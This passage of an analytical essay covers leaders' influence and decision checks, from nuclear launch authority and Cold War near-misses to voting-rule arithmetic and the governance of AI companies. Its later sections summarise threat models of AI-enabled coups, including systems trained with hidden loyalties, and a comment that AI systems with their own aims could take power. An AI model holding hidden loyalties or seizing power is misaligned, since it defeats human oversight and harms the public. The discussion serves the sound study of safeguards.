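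A harder problem is that a country with a violent past may produce both rebel leaders and a desire for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz adjusted for recent civil wars, type of government and how each leader came to power, and they compared leaders of the same country. The link between rebel experience and the pursuit of nuclear weapons survived, though they caution that rebel experience is not randomly assigned. Their model also produces some odd estimates, such as a 28 percent chance of a West German bomb programme in 1974 under Helmut Schmidt and a 76 percent chance under an otherwise identical former rebel, which is hard to believe of a country that relied on American protection. The study is good evidence of a correlation, but weaker evidence of causation than the studies of leaders' deaths.

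Leaders who want a bomb also don't always get one. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) found that all seven countries that started serious weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans defines a serious project as one with a clear commitment from the highest political level, so a lack of interest at the top does not explain the later failures.

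He blames the way rulers managed their scientists. Building a bomb requires many specialists to cooperate, report problems honestly and use their own judgement. Stalin's police state left Soviet physicists surprising professional freedom. Many later rulers relied on fear and rewards, and their scientists learned to keep quiet and avoid blame.

Iraq is Hymans's main example. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the programme in the 1980s. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, how long the first one would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and told him one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush an expensive rotor cracked on its first test. According to Carnegie Endowment's (2013) summary of Hymans's argument, Kamel also abruptly dropped the existing enrichment method for centrifuges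 and exposed the programme by buying parts on the black market. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

Hymans considers whether export controls or military attacks caused the slowdown in nuclear weapons projects. He argues that controls on nuclear exports became strict only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 seems to have strengthened Iraq's commitment. But the early projects were mostly in rich or scientifically advanced countries, and 17 cases are too few to separate the effect of management from other causes. North Korea, one of his examples of poor management, tested a far more powerful weapon in 2017 under the same kind of government.

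Saddam's case fits both studies. He counts as a former rebel and badly wanted a bomb, but the way he and his family ruled helped prevent him from getting one. A leader whom nobody can contradict may greatly affect what his country attempts and still lose the honest advice he needs to achieve it.

### Vetted and unvetted leaders

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda offered a theory of when leaders matter. Most organisations choose their leaders through a long process that removes unsuitable people. In politics, party colleagues, voters and superiors watch politicians for decades and drop those who seem too strange or too risky. Mukunda calls the people who reach the top this way filtered leaders. They resemble their rivals, so it makes little difference which of them wins.

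Others reach the top without much vetting, through an inheritance, a crisis, sudden popularity or a predecessor's death. These unfiltered leaders may do things that no ordinary candidate would. Mukunda expects them to be more extreme, so the best and the worst leaders should both come disproportionately from this group, though he does not claim that they are better or worse on average. He compared American presidents' earlier political careers with historians' rankings and found that unfiltered presidents tended to rank near the top or bottom. Abraham Lincoln, who ranks near the top, had served only one term in Congress before becoming president.

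If parties and voters vet their candidates thoroughly, a leader who dies in office usually has a similar successor. This would help explain why researchers have trouble finding leader effects in stable democracies.

The theory is hard to apply. Winston Churchill had spent almost 40 years in Parliament and held many senior posts by May 1940, but Mukunda treats him as unfiltered because his party's leaders had judged him unsuitable and only the war brought him to power. That classification is reasonable, but a researcher who already knows how a leader turned out could easily find grounds to put him in the group that fits the theory. Historians also tend to rank presidents highly if they won a great war, and their chance of doing so depends partly on when they held office. The theory is more useful for warning about risk than for predicting how one person will behave.

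### The president's authority to launch

The president of the United States can order a nuclear attack alone. An aide follows him everywhere with the "football", which holds attack options and communications equipment, and the president carries a card of codes to prove his identity. He may consult the Secretary of Defense and the generals, but he does not need their consent.

People often confuse this with the two-person rule, which applies to everyone below the president. In an underground missile control centre, two officers must act together to launch, and normally a second crew elsewhere must act as well. These rules prevent a launch that the president has not ordered, but the officers check only that an order is authentic, so the rules don't stop a launch he has ordered. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this duty, asked how he could know that an order came from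 a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

The main argument for sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine sooner. After the military had detected and confirmed an attack, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If several people had to agree, an enemy might hope to win by killing or cutting off one of them. Supporters also argue that an elected civilian should make this decision, and that allies and enemies must believe the president can carry out his threats.

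These arguments are strong when the president is responding to an attack in progress. They are much weaker for using nuclear weapons first, when the president would usually have time to consult, so most proposals concern first use. Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI shutdown bill of July 2026, have proposed that a president should need a declaration of war from Congress that expressly allows a nuclear first strike. Opponents say that a public vote would warn the enemy and that the Constitution leaves such orders to the commander-in-chief. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested a quicker rule, under which the Secretary of Defense would have to certify that the order was genuine and the Attorney General that it was legal. The president could dismiss either official, so their independence would be limited, but doing so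 in the middle of a crisis would at least alert other people.

An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, lists the existing safeguards as impeachment, removal for incapacity under the 25th Amendment, and the military's duty to refuse an illegal order, of which only refusal could work within minutes. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that officers could question an order they thought illegal. When asked what would happen next, he said he did not know.

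An American president shares control of the economy with Congress, the central bank and millions of businesses, and others have his whole term to correct him. But he faces fewer constraints in ordering a nuclear launch than most autocrats face in setting their budgets, so the finding that leaders matter little in democracies is not reassuring about launch orders. If leaders matter more when constraints are weaker, a democratic leader's character should matter most in this decision.

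Nobody can test that statistically, because no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. Perhaps vetting has kept out anyone who would, fear of retaliation would have stopped any president, or the country has been lucky. The record fits all three explanations equally well, but only the first two would be reassuring.

### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers surrounded a Soviet submarine called B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow and were suffering from extreme heat and bad air. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's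 brigade, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

There is little evidence for the formal vote in the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. Orlov told his story about 40 years later, and in his account Savitsky controlled his anger after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. A captain from another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky had come close to firing. Arkhipov himself said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. He probably reduced the danger, but it is uncertain whether the submarine would have fired without him. If he did prevent an attack, chance played a large part, because he could have sailed on another submarine.

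Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

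Petrov could not have launched anything. His job was to report, and other officers and the political leaders would still have had to decide how to respond. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have acted on a single source of information. Russia had an interest in saying so, but ground radars did exist partly to check the satellites. However, Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that autumn, and a report that the warning was real would have left them only minutes to wait for the radars. Petrov reduced the risk of a disastrous mistake, though nobody can say by how much.

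Both men were in a position to slow a decision and used their own judgement instead of assuming the worst. The two-person rule puts other people in a similar position, but they are trained to carry out a valid order and not to ask whether it is wise.

### The heads of AI companies

The War on the Rocks article compares the president's launch authority with the power of executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to release AI models. The harm from a model would come more slowly, through the people who misuse it, but one person can still decide to release it. The article argues that AI executives have even fewer restraints than the president, because nobody elected them and they answer mainly to investors. In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to be able to stop the release of risky models.

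The most direct evidence on company leaders seems to suggest that they hardly matter. Berry and Fowler applied their shuffling test to chief executives at nearly 600 large American firms between 1970 and 2015. Of nine measures, including investment and return on assets, only cash holdings varied with the chief executive by clearly more than chance. Earlier studies had reported large effects, but Berry and Fowler argue that these reflected runs of good or bad years rather than differences between executives.

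Who runs OpenAI may still matter. All nine measures are financial, and none covers whether a company released a dangerous product or ignored a warning. The test can also miss effects that explain less than about 15 percent of the variation. And it needs many changes of leader, which the newest AI companies have not had. Anthropic has had one chief executive since its founding in 2021, and OpenAI reinstated Altman after five days, so no one else led it long enough for a comparison.

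Berry and Fowler note that firms may be good at choosing and motivating their chief executives, so most chief executives perform about equally well. That might apply to Sundar Pichai, who worked at Google for eleven years before he became its chief executive, but it does not apply to Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk, who founded or helped to found the companies they run. Under Mukunda's theory, such founders should vary more, for better and for worse, than executives who rose through the ranks. Success in business does vet founders to some extent, but it selects for the ability to build a valuable company and may also reward a taste for risk.

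The studies of national leaders are only a loose guide to AI chief executives. Zuckerberg's control of Meta's votes resembles an autocrat's power, but unlike Saddam, he cannot stop his researchers from leaving for a rival. Kamel's style of management should therefore fail even faster in an AI company. Because researchers can leave, chief executives are also more exposed to competition than most autocrats, so they may have less freedom to slow down than to speed up. Another limitation is that Hymans studied whether programmes succeeded, not whether they were safe.

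None of this work can show which AI executives deserve trust. Even with decades of annual growth figures, Easterly and Pennings could not tell most good national leaders from bad ones. AI executives have much shorter records and may face their most important decision only once.

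## How checks change the chance of error: a worked model

Nobody can reliably tell which leaders have good judgement, so it matters how far a decision rule can make up for their mistakes. In this model, five judges assess a proposed action, such as testing a weapon or releasing an AI model. Each judge wants to approve good actions and reject harmful ones, but gets 20 percent of each kind wrong. One judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. The 20 percent is arbitrary, and the model is useful for comparing rules, not for predicting how often real groups fail.

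### Four rules

If one judge decides alone as leader, 20 percent of harmful actions go ahead and so do 80 percent of good ones.

If any of the five judges may act alone, a harmful action is avoided only when all five reject it. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so 67 percent of harmful actions go ahead. More than 99.9 percent of good actions also go ahead, because all five judges would have to be wrong to stop one.

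If any of the five can veto an action, a harmful one goes ahead only if all five approve it by mistake, which has a chance of 0.2⁵, or 0.03 percent. But a good action also needs all five to approve it, so only 33 percent of good actions go ahead.

Under majority rule, a harmful action goes ahead if at least three of the five judges are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three judges, so the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12 percent. Four wrong judges add 0.64 percent and five add 0.03 percent, for a total of 5.8 percent. By the same arithmetic, 94.2 percent of good actions go ahead.

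The majority's advantage over one leader is an example of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If judges are independent, equally accurate, and right more often than not, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each judge is right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time with three judges and 98.8 percent with eleven.

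The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies, where every level can veto a project, with polyarchies, where any one unit can approve it alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which require a number of approvals between these two extremes. In a committee of fixed size, requiring more approvals stops more bad projects but also more good ones. A majority of five stops more bad projects and approves more good ones than a single leader does, but only because it uses four more people's judgement, and their time costs money.

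Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the free-action problem. When several people can each take an action, the one who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. If each person's chance of error is p, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which rises as N grows. This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. One of their examples is The Progressive's article on the hydrogen bomb, which dealt with a secret that four governments are thought to have known and kept.

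Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position share their information, defer to the group, or take into account that they are probably the most optimistic. In the five-judge model, a judge who favours an action that the other four have rejected should conclude that it is probably harmful. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the share of harmful actions that go ahead from 67 to 20 percent.

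### Mistakes that judges share

The majority and the veto both depend heavily on the judges making mistakes independently. Suppose that half the time, four of the judges copy the fifth. The group is then no better than a single judge, and the majority passes 20 percent of harmful actions. The other half of the time it passes 5.8 percent, so overall it passes about 13 percent.

| Rule | Harmful actions, independent judges | Good actions, independent judges | Harmful actions, copying half the time | Good actions, copying half the time |
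|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Any one may act | 67% | 99.97% | 44% | 90% |
| Any one may veto | 0.03% | 33% | 10% | 56% |
| Majority | 5.8% | 94.2% | 13% | 87% |

Copying roughly doubles the chance of failure under majority rule but multiplies it by about 300 under a veto rule. An organisation with five people who can each say no may therefore be much less safe than it looks.

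Judges can make the same mistake without copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another but does not make their errors independent, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. If Sam Altman had left something out of what he told OpenAI's board in 2023, all the outside directors might have missed it. A leader who picks advisers with similar views creates the same problem.

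Shared funding can be worse than shared information. A misleading report may push the judges either way, but a funder who wants a project approved always pushes towards approval. If the judges give in to such a funder half the time, the majority passes about 53 percent of the harmful actions the funder wants, and the veto passes 50 percent. Five auditors who all depend on the same client for income could fail this way even if each is competent.

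How the judges come to agree also matters. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, uses a standard model in which each voter separately follows an outside opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the opinion leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². When π is one half, the correlation is 0.25, compared with 0.5 when all five judges together copy one judge half the time.

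The majority does slightly worse here, despite the lower correlation. When the opinion leader wrongly favours a harmful action, each judge has a 60 percent chance of approving it, and the majority approves it 68 percent of the time. When the opinion leader is right, the majority approves it only 0.9 percent of the time. Overall, the majority approves 14 percent of harmful actions. The veto lets through 1.6 percent, fewer than under the other kind of copying, because one judge who ignores the opinion leader can still stop the action. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews earlier work, notes that groups with the same correlation between votes can differ greatly in accuracy.

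Adding more judges would not fix this. If π is one half, the majority in a very large group would repeat the opinion leader's mistakes, so its error rate would approach 20 percent. Adding judges can remove nearly all the error only if each follows the opinion leader less than 37.5 percent of the time, because above that level most judges are wrong whenever the opinion leader is.

Judges may still do better by talking to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually makes people more accurate as well as more alike. If it raised each judge's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent but led all five to copy one judge half the time, the majority would pass 5.4 percent of harmful actions, slightly fewer than the 5.8 percent without discussion.

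### A more accurate leader

Supporters of a strong leader could object that the best person for the job is more accurate than everyone else. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) shows how to weight the votes of independent judges with different abilities. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, each vote should have a weight of ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is now the chance that the judge is right.

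A leader who is right 90 percent of the time should have about 1.6 times the voting weight of a judge who is right 80 percent of the time. In a group of one such leader and four such judges, that extra weight never changes the result, so a simple majority is still best. The majority is wrong 4.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the leader alone.

If the leader is right 95 percent of the time and each of his four colleagues is right 80 percent of the time, his vote should count for slightly more than two of theirs. The best rule is then that he decides unless all four disagree with him. The group is wrong 3.1 percent of the time under that rule, 3.5 percent under a simple majority and 5 percent if the leader decides alone. He should ignore his colleagues completely only if he is right more than 99.6 percent of the time.

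The case for a simple majority is weaker when abilities vary widely. *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule* cites simulations in which each of five judges could have any accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. A simple majority was the best possible rule in only 2.2 percent of cases, and rule by the most accurate judge was best in 19.9 percent. A compromise that gives the most accurate judge extra weight was best most often.

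But a group can use that compromise only if it knows who the best judge is, and a mistake about this can spread through appointments. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people control appointments.

### The cost of delay

A leader can usually decide faster than a group. Take 100 good and 100 harmful proposals, and assume that a harmful action does as much harm as a good one does good. The leader approves 80 good proposals and 20 harmful ones, a net value of 60 good actions. The majority approves 94.2 and 5.8 on average, a net value of 88.4. The majority is still better unless waiting for the vote destroys more than about 30 percent of the good actions' value. Delaying an AI release by a few weeks would rarely destroy that much of its value, but a president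 with ten minutes to answer a missile attack could lose everything by waiting for a vote.

The group can save time by having all five judges review a proposal at once. If they review it one after another and any of them can stop it, a harmful proposal gets an average of 1.25 reviews before someone rejects it or all five approve it. A good one gets 3.4, so most of the delay falls on good proposals. Sah and Stiglitz add that delay does more harm when a competitor may finish first, as in a race for a patent.

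### When a veto is worth its cost

The veto stops nearly every harmful action but also two-thirds of the good ones. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose good and harmful proposals are equally common, a good action is worth 1, and a harmful one costs H. The average value per pair of proposals, one good and one harmful, is then:

- One leader: 0.8 − 0.2H
- Majority: 0.942 − 0.058H
- Veto: 0.328 − 0.0003H

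The veto beats one leader when H is above 2.4, and it beats a majority when H is above 10.7. The group could instead require four approvals out of five, which would let through 0.7 percent of harmful actions and 74 percent of good ones. The veto beats that rule only when H is above 64.

Each judge is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so each approval multiplies the odds that an action is good by four, and each rejection divides them by four. If half of all proposals are harmful, four approvals and one rejection put the odds that the action is good at 4³, or 64 to 1. A lone objection should therefore stop it only if the possible harm is more than 64 times the possible benefit. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, that threshold rises to 576 times.

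By the same reasoning, five approvals give odds of 1,024 to 1. If the harm would be more than 1,024 times the benefit, even unanimous approval does not justify the action, and the group should ban it instead of voting on it. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that at least one voting rule is worth using.

These odds are much lower if the judges sometimes copy one another. If all five votes follow one judge's opinion half the time, unanimous approval gives odds of only 5.6 to 1, because it may reflect one person's opinion. A four-to-one vote would be better evidence that the action is good, since it shows that the judges did not all copy one judge. For very dangerous actions, making the existing judges independent may therefore be more useful than giving more people a veto.

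Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a veto. H is small if people can quickly undo a harmful action, but larger if the damage lasts, whereas someone can often propose a rejected good action again. Henry Smyth made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in 1949. If the judges take a fresh look each time, a good action passes the veto after about three attempts on average, so the group loses time but not the whole benefit.

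A harmful proposal can also return after being rejected. Over ten attempts, a harmful action has a 45 percent chance of getting past a majority at least once, but only a 0.3 percent chance of getting past the veto. The veto's advantage shrinks if the judges see the same misleading evidence each time.

A veto is therefore worthwhile when the harm would be permanent and many times greater than the benefit lost by saying no, and when the judges' mistakes are independent. Letting any one judge act alone is better than relying on one leader if the harm is less than 0.42 times the benefit, and better than requiring a majority if it is less than 0.09 times the benefit.

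This helps answer the main objection to the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who acted against the views of their contemporaries, and that it is unclear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses their concession against them.

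The objection is strong for actions that can do little damage, such as publishing most scientific ideas. But a long record of harmless dissent is weak evidence about actions that could kill millions of people, because their possible harm is so much greater relative to their benefit.

### Bad motives and rivals outside the rule

The model assumes that all five judges want the same thing. If a sole leader wants a harmful action for his own benefit, it always goes ahead. One such person among the five raises the share of harmful actions that pass from 5.8 to 18 percent under majority rule, and from 0.03 to 0.16 percent under the veto. But under the veto, a judge who wants to block everything for selfish reasons could stop every good action, whereas a majority would still pass 82 percent of them.

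People may also vote differently under different rules. A judge with a veto might approve an action he has doubts about, reasoning that his vote matters only if the other four approve and that four colleagues are unlikely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of strategic voting, and notes that members of a large group may make less effort because each feels less responsible. Either effect would make the veto less safe than the figures suggest.

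For AI, the model's most serious omission is that a rule binds only the people who accept it. Suppose one company gives each of five independent judges a veto, while a rival with a single leader considers the same harmful action. The chance that at least one company goes ahead is still 20 percent, almost all of it from the rival. With five companies, each run by one leader, the chance is 67 percent, the same as when any of five judges may act alone. If each company instead let a majority of five judges decide, the chance would be 26 percent.

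Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem between countries. If each country follows its own law, the one with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. They also consider five nations voting on a project to cool the climate when one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other four can leave that nation out of the vote, but excluding it does not stop it from acting.

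## The case for institutional checks and the case for trusted leaders

A voting rule protects people only if the most powerful decision-makers accept it, and some of them have reasons not to. Supporters of institutional checks think no single person should make the largest decisions about transformative AI. Others would rather rely on a careful leader who understands the technology and can act quickly.

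### The argument for checks

The argument has four premises:

1. Some decisions about transformative AI may be impossible to reverse.
2. Nobody can guarantee a leader's judgement or motives.
3. Checks on those decisions prevent more harm than they cause.
4. People can build checks that a determined leader cannot remove.

If all four are true, no leader should be able to make those decisions alone.

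Many decisions about AI are easy to reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. Caution can also do permanent harm, for instance if a hostile country gains a lead that nobody can close. Supporters of checks can concede both points and limit their argument to decisions that may be irreversible. Nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. A government that hands control of its weapons to AI systems may not be able to take it back.

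Committee members also have flawed judgement and mixed motives, so a sceptic could use the second premise against institutions. For example, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission issued a construction permit for a reactor that its own safety advisers doubted. But the argument assumes only that committee members make different mistakes, not that they are wiser than leaders. If their mistakes differ, one person's error or ambition is not enough to cause a disaster.

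In the worked model, a majority made far fewer mistakes than one leader. The main objections to the claim that checks do more good than harm are that a group may have no time to vote in an emergency and that its vote does not bind foreign rivals such as China.

An organisation can solve much of the speed problem by letting one person stop dangerous work at once and requiring several to agree before it restarts. Rivals are a harder problem. A country that holds back alone may be worse off if the danger is that another country will use advanced AI as a weapon, but building it first gains a country nothing if the danger is that people lose control of the system itself. Both dangers may be real, so nobody can show in general that checks on one country's companies reduce the total risk. The case for checks is stronger when they stop one faulty system than when they slow a whole industry.

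Institutions can also come to serve the people they supervise. An AI regulator would need staff who understand the newest systems, and most such people work for the companies or could earn more there. The Atomic Energy Commission was close to the industry it licensed, yet its staff's findings led a power company to abandon its site at Bodega Bay. A partly captured regulator can therefore be better than none, though a fully captured one may be worse than none because it falsely reassures the public.

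### Leaders who no longer need other people

Even an honest regulator depends on other people to carry out its orders. A court has no troops, and a board cannot run a company whose staff reject it, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. Ultimately, soldiers, officials and engineers restrain a leader, because he needs them and they may refuse him. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, and within hours lawmakers met and voted to end martial law.

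Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint in three ways:

- A head of state or company could replace officials, soldiers or employees with AI systems that obey him personally.
- Someone who controls how a company trains its models could give them a hidden loyalty, which would stay in place when an army or a ministry adopted them.
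- A small group could have sole use of systems that surpass everyone else at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The argument assumes that AI systems will become reliable enough to replace much of an army or a civil service, which nobody has yet shown. If they do, the argument undermines the fourth premise, because most existing checks eventually depend on somebody refusing to cooperate. It does not help the case for trusted leaders, though, because nobody could remove a leader who did not need other people's cooperation.

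Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems. These measures would give AI systems some of the power to refuse that soldiers have. But whoever trains a system can also remove its refusals, so other people would need the right to inspect the training, and they would have to win that right while leaders still depend on them.

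Even a selfish leader would have a reason for caution. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who tried to seize power with AI would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use other people to control them. If the systems had their own aims, they could then take power themselves.

### The argument for a trusted leader

The opposing argument has three premises:

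1. The decisive choices about transformative AI will come quickly and require technical knowledge.
2. Existing institutions have neither the speed nor the knowledge.
3. People can find a careful leader and keep that person in charge.

On this view, the safest course is to give such a leader a free hand.

Some of the decisive choices are likely to be slow. Companies take months to train a leading model and years to build the largest data centres. In 2026 OpenAI took two months to understand what its agents were doing, and a faster decision-maker would not have shortened that time. Supporters of a strong leader can reply that if AI systems come to do most AI research, months of progress might take days. Their argument about knowledge is stronger. Dario Amodei trained as a physicist and has led AI research, so he can judge much of the evidence himself, whereas Churchill could not tell Lindemann's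 good advice from his bad.

The second premise is largely true in the United States, where no agency can currently order a company to stop training a model. But the nuclear regulator's 1979 shutdown order shows that a government body can act firmly on technical evidence when legislators give it the staff and powers. Whether legislators will do so in time is much less certain.

The third premise is the weakest, because the studies of leaders offer no reliable way to identify a good one. Supporters could answer that the leader need only meet the lower standard of being better than the likely alternative. But people also have to make sure the leader stays careful. If he changes, or if they misjudged him, someone must be able to replace him, and any person or body with that power is a check. The argument for a trusted leader therefore works only if at least one check is strong enough to remove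 him.

### Why scientists founded AI companies

Several founders of AI companies expected someone to build very powerful AI, distrusted whoever was in the lead, and concluded that they should build it first. Their reasoning is close to Burja and Lerangis's advice that a person who wants to reliably affect decisions must become the decision-maker.

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. Two years later, when Musk wanted control of the company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship and should not adopt a structure that would let him become a dictator. They also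 asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive so much. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, hoping that a company more concerned with safety could influence the rest of the industry.

Each founder had some reason to distrust the others, but each new company also added a competitor. Google had its own language models, yet released a public chatbot only after OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz (2025) describes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. It also suggests that spending on safety can increase total risk if it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner. Nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without these companies, but their founders'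 concern about safety did not prevent a race.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about AI for more than 20 years, rejects the founders' reasoning. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the book's website, advises policymakers not to give company heads "any sway". It argues that a plan is worthless if Altman or the head of Google can defeat it by refusing. It adds that OpenAI's investors and staff might replace Altman if he tried to close the company, and that another company would carry on if he succeeded. The page says most of these executives do not seem honest enough to bargain with. With low confidence, it calls Hassabis the least bad of them, though it mentions people who said they founded their own companies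 because they feared him.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the race to superintelligence everywhere. According to the page, governments would need experts in chips, data centres and monitoring other countries more than experts in making AI more powerful. Company heads could give their views but would have no vote, which was roughly Szilard's position in 1945.

The claim that company heads have little power to improve matters looks too strong after the pauses of 2026. OpenAI shelved a model, and its investors did not oust its leaders. But those pauses were partial and temporary, and the events of 2023 suggest that investors would resist a permanent halt. Yudkowsky and Soares's distrust of the executives is a personal judgement, though their conclusion does not depend on it. Even honest executives have a large financial interest in continuing, which is a good reason to deny them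 a veto while still hearing their evidence.

### A company or the state

A government would normally have to enforce a halt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would and should take charge of the most advanced AI work within a few years. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command superintelligence, which he expected to matter as much to military power as nuclear weapons. He argued that a government project would have a clear chain of command, and that Congress, the courts and elections would restrain the people at the top. He expected companies to still do much of the work, as arms manufacturers do.

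Aschenbrenner is right that a government has sources of legitimacy and restraint that a start-up lacks. But a clear chain of command can leave the decision to one person, as it does with American nuclear weapons. A single state project would also give the president's subordinates exclusive use of the strongest systems, with no domestic rival able to detect or resist misuse. Davidson and colleagues think this is one of the conditions that would make a seizure of power easier.

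Yann LeCun considers centralised control of AI, including control by a few companies, a greater danger than an AI takeover. In 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in very few hands. He wants developers to publish their models so that anyone can use and change them. That would prevent a monopoly, but it would also let the least careful user determine the outcome. Much of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore about how much damage a careless user could do. Open publication is the best protection against tyranny if that damage would be very small, but some body must be able to forbid it if the damage would be great.

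### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested what happens when a company says no to the government. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while these limits applied, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

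That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

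Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made the argument more carefully. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it could not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses the army.

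The government's evidence that Anthropic wanted such a veto was thin. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said the company proposed at a December 2025 meeting that officials call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. If so, an executive might have had to approve a use of Claude in the middle of an operation, which would have come close to overriding the military. But the proposal was an offer to relax a ban. The limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used its models.

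Anthropic could withhold its own product but could not block any military decision, so it was not a check on the Pentagon. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The Pentagon had also found other suppliers after Google withdrew from Project Maven. Amodei's refusal would be a veto only if Anthropic were the sole supplier of something the military needed, or if every supplier refused.

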